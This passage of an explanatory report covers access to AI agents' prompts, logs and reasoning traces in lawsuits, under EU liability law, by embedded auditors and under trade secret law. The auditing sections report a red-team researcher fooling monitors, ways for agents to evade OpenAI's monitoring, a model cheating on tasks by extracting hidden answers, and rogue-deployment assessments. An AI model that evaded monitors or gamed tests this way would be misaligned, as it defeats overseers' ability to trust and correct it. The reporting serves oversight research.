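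The companies asked for the prompts. The environmental group relied on a 2024 agreement between the parties that protected experts' drafts and notes but did not mention AI. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts that Oreskes or her team had used. The law firm Dechert believes this was the first federal decision to require an expert witness to disclose prompts. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reported that the district court suspended the order in June while it considered the group's objections.

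On 20 November District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected every objection and gave the group until 18 December to comply. The group had presented the prompts as protected working material, but Oliver treated them as part of the basis for Oreskes's opinions, because they determined which documents she read. The ruling matters for agent records because it distinguishes the method used to reach a result from the drafting of it.

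By the same logic, the baker would do well to request the message in which the bank's agent told a subagent to "find out about trading conditions on Mill Street", since it determined what evidence the agent had. The analogy is imperfect because experts have special disclosure duties that a bank does not, and the ruling does not cover a model's reasoning between prompt and answer.

The order may also produce less than the companies hoped. The environmental group told them in August 2025 that it had not stored its experimental prompts, and Minerva26 reports that no complete record exists.

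Prompts can be damaging when they do survive. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported on a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. An expert witness for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to write a report defending the company, and the prompts came to light. The prompt quoted in the headline showed that the expert had asked for the report's conclusion, which a reader could not have learned from the finished report alone.

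### Privilege and the person at the keyboard

A harmed person cannot obtain some records even if they are relevant. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 two federal courts reached opposite results on whether these rules cover a person's conversations with a chatbot.

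In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare notes on his defence. A judge in New York let prosecutors read them. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the terms of the consumer service gave the executive no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He had also prepared the notes without instructions from his lawyers.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer used ChatGPT to help with her case. The employer asked for her prompts and the answers, and a Michigan judge refused the request. He considered the chatbot a tool, not a person, so using it did not count as giving her work to an opponent.

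The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, and the civil rules expressly protect material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The courts do disagree about whether material stays confidential after someone types it into a chatbot, and until higher courts settle that, the answer may depend on where the case is heard. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) argues that the technology matters less than who wrote the prompts, why, and under which terms of service.

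Under this approach, the original loan file is not privileged, because the agent created it in the ordinary course of business, when nobody was preparing for a lawsuit. If the bank's lawyers later told another agent to investigate the baker's complaint, the bank would have a good argument for withholding that second agent's plans and drafts. If the baker has asked a chatbot how strong her claim is, the bank may ask to read that conversation.

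She would also have to be careful with any records she obtained, because courts often attach a protective order that limits what the recipient can do with confidential documents. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself without a lawyer in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. He had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying in writing the safeguards that the order required. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing, since the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge found that giving the agent access was enough to break the order. An AI agent may be the only affordable way for someone without a lawyer to read thousands of pages of logs, so access to them can be useless if the wording of a protective order rules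 out using one.

### Getting a log admitted

A person harmed by an agent may obtain a record that a court then refuses to accept as evidence. In the United States, the party offering a record must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence that it is what they say it is. For a computer record, they can describe the process that created it and show that the process gives accurate results, which is hard if the log does not identify the model version. A qualified person can also certify the record in writing, which may make a live witness unnecessary.

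The next obstacle is the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court when someone offers them as proof of what they assert. The rule applies to statements by people, so a log line that a program generated automatically is usually not hearsay. The baker would have little trouble in any case, because a party can generally use its opponent's own statements against it. The bank would have a harder time relying on its own log. It might offer the log as a regular business record, but a judge can exclude such a record if its source or the way it was made seems untrustworthy. The baker could challenge the log on that ground if the bank alone controlled it and there was no outside copy.

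These rules do not test whether a machine's conclusions are sound. An expert who testified that roadworks would reduce the baker's sales would have to show that the opinion rested on sufficient facts and a reliable method, properly applied. The bank could submit the agent's assessment without meeting that standard. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the expert standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments.

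The proposed rule would probably affect traces and risk scores more than activity logs. "Credit bureau query, 14:02:11" records an event, while "sales could fall" is the kind of inference an expert might draw. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery reported that the proposal was still unsettled and that the responsible committee was due to return to it in the autumn. It also had not yet seen a court order that directly tested the authentication of an agent's log.

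### Product liability in the European Union

Courts in many EU countries have narrower powers than American courts to make a company hand over documents before trial. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will change this for some people harmed by an agent. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, without requiring the victim to prove negligence, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

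Suppose a man asks an agent on his home computer to free up some disk space, and it deletes twenty years of family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes, as well as death, injury and damage to property. He could sue the company that made the agent, and possibly the company that supplied the model inside it. The directive's rules on evidence would help him in stages:

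1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. He might have a backup list showing that the photographs existed that morning, and the agent's closing message.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
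3. If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it, but the technology is so complex that he would still find it excessively difficult to prove his case, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. He has to show only that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the man had confirmed the deletion himself. But the presumptions still give it a reason to disclose a damaging log, because under the directive it could lose the argument about the defect by withholding the log. Without them, it would do best to withhold it.

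However, the presumption applies only when a company fails to disclose evidence it has. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days under its normal schedule could say it had none to disclose, and the directive sets no minimum retention period. The man has three years to sue from when he learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But if he waited even two months, he might have to rely on arguing that his case was too complex to prove.

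Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older law still covers an agent that went on sale in November, although a substantial modification could bring it under the new rules. If a country misses the deadline, the man could not rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts would have to interpret existing law consistently with it as far as possible.

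The directive won't help the baker, because it does not cover purely financial losses, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own to support a claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in ordinary fault-based claims, which might have included hers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. If she sued, she would have to rely on her country's disclosure rules and whatever her GDPR request had produced.

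## How much do independent auditors get to see?

Regulators can demand an AI company's records by law, and the baker can ask a court for hers. Independent auditors usually have neither option and see only what the company agrees to show them. During 2026, companies expanded this access from using a model over the internet to reading raw reasoning traces and internal transcripts and working at desks in the companies' offices. But the companies still limit what most auditors can examine, and they can remove evidence from what auditors publish.

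### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model.

With black-box access, an auditor can send the model prompts and read its outputs, which can include the raw reasoning trace. The auditor may also get earlier versions of the model, or one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. With this access to the model behind the bank's agent, an auditor could rerun the baker's application with and without the roadworks and read the trace each time.

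Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes to produce its text, such as the probability of each possible next word. After "sales could fall", the auditor could see whether "Decline" had a 95% or a 55% chance of coming next. A black-box auditor would have to run the model many times to estimate this. Grey-box access can also let the auditor train the model further on custom data, which may reveal behaviour that ordinary prompts don't.

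With white-box access, an auditor can inspect and change the model's internal activity. For example, they could look for a pattern associated with the baker's surname, remove it and see whether the decision changed. Li and colleagues did something similar with an open-weight model. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

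Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these depths with background information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with raw traces | Standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
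| 2 | Grey-box | Detailed methods of internal tests, technical settings | At least 20 working days |
| 3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts, design of the software around the model | More than 20 working days |

The levels are an interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not list what that includes. It says only that a company can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to levels 1, 2 and 3, and consider level 1 the minimum.

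Charnock and colleagues make an indirect case for including raw traces in the minimum. They note that the Code expects signatories to provide traces to outsiders who monitor a model after its release, and argue that providing them before release is no riskier or more expensive. They accept that others may read the Code differently. In practice, two of the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had less than a week, short of the 20 days.

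The levels are designed for testing a model's capabilities, so they are less useful for investigating an agent's past actions. At level 1, an auditor can read traces from new tests. Only level 3 adds transcripts of the company's own past tests, and no level includes records of an agent's work for a customer. An auditor with full level 3 access to the baker's model would still have to ask the bank for her file.

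### From test access to a desk in the office

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was the broadest outside assessment of the first half of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

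The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

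One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving agent. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This suggests that an agent's scratch work could be valuable to an auditor, although the researcher had no reason to disguise the notes.

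Access did not grow steadily. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and could read its raw traces, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about the results. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

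That evaluation also shows why auditors need to see more than scores. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours, beyond what its tests can reliably measure, if it counted them as successes. Someone who saw only which tasks the model had passed could not have known which passes involved cheating.

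AI companies promised much more access in September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in came out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these principles included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them.

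In mid-October METR set out its approach to transparency and proposed a way to assess the systems that monitor agents inside AI companies. Under this approach, METR can tell readers that a company has redacted something and whether an important finding depended on the redacted material. Assessing a monitor requires transcripts of what agents did, because an auditor who sees only the alerts cannot know what the monitor missed. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to such an assessment.

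### The terms in autumn 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Syzov, 2026) reported that the team had six members. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

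OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, is assessing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.
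- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The terms differ considerably:

| Auditor | Who chooses the records | Raw traces | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, using internal tools | Probably, through those tools | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance | METR's own assessments, with no company veto |
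| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI provides selected models and relevant data | Probably, since Apollo is testing whether harmful reasoning is detectable | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one agreed training run | Probably, in transcripts from training and tests | Unclear, but METR's policy is to disclose redactions that matter | Unclear |
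| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which decides on requests for more | Yes | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear, but Goodfire sees internal activity | Unclear | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The information Anthropic can redact includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

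Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four at OpenAI. Transluce's staff can read raw traces from a handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, and a large number of transcripts from past training and tests. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce will report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which may be the ones the public knows least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

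Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Access to records therefore makes interviews more useful. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo also has the monitor's log, it can report the gap without OpenAI's confirmation. If it doesn't have the log and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

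### Scope and independence

Critics say that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This could discourage employees who have something to report from contacting Apollo.

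Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review. A narrow scope is reasonable for a six-week pilot, but it becomes a problem if the company also chooses which claims are reviewed, because an auditor can then do excellent work on a question that is not the most important one.

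The other criticism concerns the auditors' independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

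Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Both get a desk and a laptop, but the evaluators lack the supervisors' powers. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, who can demand records the bank would prefer to keep private. If Anthropic refuses a request from METR, METR can only report the refusal.

METR's position on money is stronger. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

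Auditors who are both expert and distant from the industry are hard to find, because few people outside it know how these systems work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both expertise and independence among its requirements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. If a second group can repeat a test, the first group's ties to the industry matter less.

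The companies limit publication mainly because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic lists computing resources and training among commercially sensitive subjects, and says it lets evaluators see such material so that they can publish reasoned conclusions about it. Charnock and colleagues note that companies also need staff to set up secure access and answer evaluators' questions, and that long evaluations can delay a release. They think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated contact person.

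### What closer access reveals

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller, private version. In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But METR thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have correctly concluded that the risk was low but given too much credit to the monitoring, which matters because the models' abilities are growing.

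In the public version of the same report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a note that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

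METR then assessed for itself how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training runs and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to Brinsa the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers its conclusions but little of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not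 discuss, but said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This redaction right covered more than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment began in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Later reports will show whether the narrower terms leave more of the evidence unredacted.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, describes how one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system directly. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. Traces from the monitored agents, however many, would not have revealed this gap in coverage.

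The Hugging Face investigation started from records of a past incident. METR's transcripts were incomplete, but outsiders could still work out how the agents had behaved and what incentives they had.

Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents involved in the incident if it had been running. An investigator could not check this claim from the transcripts alone. They would need to run the monitor, as it was at the time, on the original traces, and also see how many false alarms it raised on ordinary work.

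METR's new agreement with OpenAI gives it some of the access it asked for after the investigation. METR can run versions of the model from the chosen training run, read transcripts from training and tests, and see the monitoring records. But the agreement covers only that run, so METR would need new permission to investigate an incident elsewhere in the company.

### Figures that every developer could publish

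Embedded auditors can visit only a few companies, and their reports appear months apart. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest proposed a more regular form of disclosure in a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and to publish four indicators with each major model:

- Naturalness is how far the traces are in readable human language. The workshop paper proposed measuring it as the share of the text that counts as human language.
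- Faithfulness takes several tests, which the developer would run both before and after the later stages of training.
- Detection is the share of harmful actions that the monitoring system misses in standard tests.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor does when it can read the trace as well as the agent's actions.

Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs from the actions alone and 85 when it also has the trace, with the same false alarm rate. The uplift from the trace is then 25 percentage points. If the uplift falls to zero, either the traces have become uninformative or monitors can detect harmful runs equally well without them. In both cases, auditors would have less reason to insist on reading the traces.

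Davies and Guest wanted indicators that were informative and practical to disclose. They started with 21 candidates and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether an outsider could verify the result. The final list depends on judgement, since one author assigned the scores, the other reviewed them, and about ten researchers commented on the leading candidates.

Davies and Bearman updated the proposal in November. They changed the measure of naturalness to a score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), given by an AI grader whose scores developers check against human ratings. They also found that, by mid-October, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published the full set of indicators, though each indicator was reported by at least one company. The companies' methods differ too much for easy comparison. Google DeepMind reports readability on the proposed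 scale but does not report faithfulness systematically, while OpenAI and Anthropic test faithfulness in different ways.

An outsider without the traces cannot reproduce any of these scores. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access to embedded evaluators, governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations, on agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific safety question. A few samples would also reveal hard-to-read passages that a high average score could hide. In one recent incident report, OpenAI had to print "plain-language interpretations" beside passages written by its agents.

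The November version adds information about the model's architecture, because a trace is less useful if the model can do difficult reasoning without writing it down. In the spring, METR had enough of this information to establish that the most capable model at each of the four companies could not do long chains of reasoning without a trace. In September, news reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra had a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning internally. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and outsiders cannot tell from the traces whether it is true.

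Publishing the figures may not be enough to stop them from getting worse. OpenAI drew considerable criticism, including from a US senator, when it disclosed how much harder GPT-6 Astra was to monitor, but it still released the model.

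## Do trade secrets justify withholding reasoning traces?

AI companies restrict what auditors can read and publish partly to keep information from competitors, and they guard raw reasoning traces especially closely. If the bank asked its model provider to decrypt the baker's trace, the provider would probably say the trace is a trade secret. Even if that were true, the provider might still have no good reason to withhold the trace from a court or a regulator.

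### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, set much the same three tests:

- Secrecy: people in the field do not generally know the information and cannot readily get it.
- Value: the information is commercially valuable because it is secret.
- Protection: the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The provider's trade secret claim is strongest for large collections of raw traces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not show these traces to ordinary customers, and a rival could train a model on them. All three companies also encrypt the traces they send out. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues got past this encryption in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), but the law requires only reasonable protection.

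A single trace may lack the commercial value required of a trade secret. For example, it would be worth nothing to an AI company to learn that Mill Street keeps being closed for roadworks. The baker's trace also mentions the bank's threshold of 1.25, which another bank might like to know, but that secret would belong to the bank, not the AI provider.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, may be a trade secret, depending on what it contains. The bank's prompt might contain lending rules that competitors could copy and applicants could exploit. But a prompt that is already public does not qualify. Users often get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, and Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since 2024.

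A log of tool calls is a weak candidate for trade secret protection. The baker's part of the log shows that the bank queried a credit bureau at 14:02:11 and found one late payment, which the bureau knows about and the baker can find out. Thousands of entries together might reveal which data suppliers the bank uses and how it combines them, so the bank has a better case for withholding the whole log than for withholding her part. The model provider has hardly any claim to secrecy, because the bank's own software wrote the log.

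The customer data in the log is not the provider's secret. The baker's cash flow is information about her own business, and trade secret law doesn't justify hiding it from her. Some logs contain customers' secrets, such as source code that a coding agent has edited. A provider should not show that code to strangers, but the secret belongs to the customer, who can agree to disclose it.

### How a rival learns from traces

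The main commercial reason for hiding raw traces is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival would do it like this:

1. It collects a large number of questions, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks.
2. It puts them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the responses.
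3. It throws out responses that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining responses word by word.
5. The student then writes similar responses to questions it has never seen.

If the responses contain only answers, the student model learns those answers but gets little practice in the reasoning that leads to them. Sunny Cheung, a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, says that getting a model to produce the right output is comparatively easy and that "teaching it the reasoning behind the answer is much harder". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls reasoning traces a prime target for this reason.

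Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the difference. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read, and one of their students was a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained copies of the student on different parts of R1's responses to 10,000 questions and then tested them:

| What the student trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
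|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Answers and raw traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

On the science test, the student trained on raw traces scored twice as high as the one trained on answers alone, which did worse than it had before training. On MATH500, though, training on traces raised the student's score by only one point, perhaps because Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for that kind of test.

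These results support the providers' claim that traces are valuable, but hiding the traces doesn't fully protect that value. Zhang and colleagues also trained a student model on only R1's answers and summaries of its reasoning, and it scored 36.3% on the science test. That is about two-thirds of the way from the answers-only score to the score with raw traces.

### From o1 to encrypted traces

OpenAI set the precedent for withholding reasoning traces in September 2024 with o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning. Developers using the API paid for every reasoning token but, as Asimov's Addendum points out, did not get even the summary.

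In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the traces: user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the traces, and objected that developers could no longer see how the model had handled their prompts.

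OpenAI also reportedly threatened to ban users who asked about the reasoning. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024) criticised this, but noted that OpenAI's safety team and its outside evaluators could see the traces. So even in 2024, the company gave at least some overseers access that it denied to customers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and showed its traces to everyone. Users liked this, and it put pressure on Western companies to be more open. OpenAI began to show more reasoning in ChatGPT, but *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2025) found that this reasoning was short and sometimes looked like a summary. Anthropic went further for a while. According to Asimov's Addendum, it showed the full reasoning and had the most transparent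 policy of the companies compared.

That openness had ended by July 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all returning traces to developers in encrypted form, with at most a summary. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* that Anthropic's documentation offered the full text only under an enterprise agreement, and advises people to learn this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

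Raw traces are still available from open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and OpenAI's own gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore treats only some reasoning traces as secret, and withholds those of the models it considers most worth copying.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

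Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They list the extraction of reasoning among the companies' tactics and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

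Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch,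 a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling it "part of the reason".

The Chinese government defends distillation as a standard technique. Its commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too (Prothom Alo, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that copying brings a lasting advantage, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

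Even if distillation is only one factor, the outputs of leading models clearly have commercial value. But much of the reported copying did not depend on raw traces. MiniMax's campaign made up about four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted and targeted coding and tool use, which any paying customer can observe. The copying also went through customer accounts, cloud platforms and resellers, not through audits or lawsuits.

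### Would an overseer's access do the same harm?

A provider that publishes all its traces gives rivals free training data, but letting an auditor read some of them would not necessarily cause the same harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the effect of distillation depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect. Most overseers need far fewer outputs than a rival does.

Resolving the baker's dispute might require the original trace and the 60 from rerunning her application. An auditor checking the bank for discrimination might want several hundred traces. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 examples in their experiment and describe public training sets of 114,000 and 1.2 million examples. The smallest campaign that Anthropic reported, DeepSeek's, was about 500 times the size of a 300-file audit.

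However, even a small set of reasoning traces can be valuable if it is well chosen. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with carefully selected reasoning traces. When the researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned, it beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

Few auditors would have a collection like that. Several hundred loan decisions would teach a student model little beyond how one bank's agent assesses small businesses. But METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A rival would certainly have wanted them, because they showed some of OpenAI's most capable agents working on difficult problems.

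A single trace can also harm a provider if it reveals a security weakness or the rules a model uses to decide what to refuse. Every overseer who keeps a copy is another target for hackers, including those who work for governments.

These are good reasons to control what overseers copy and publish, but not to stop them from reading the traces. A company normally keeps trade secret protection when it shows the information to someone who has a duty of confidence, which is how it can share secrets with its own employees and suppliers. OpenAI has let METR and Transluce read raw traces without giving up its claim that they are confidential.

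A trace also loses commercial value as models improve. If the baker's case took three years to reach a court, the model used to refuse her loan would probably be obsolete, and a rival would have little reason to copy it.

### Traces rewritten to resist copying

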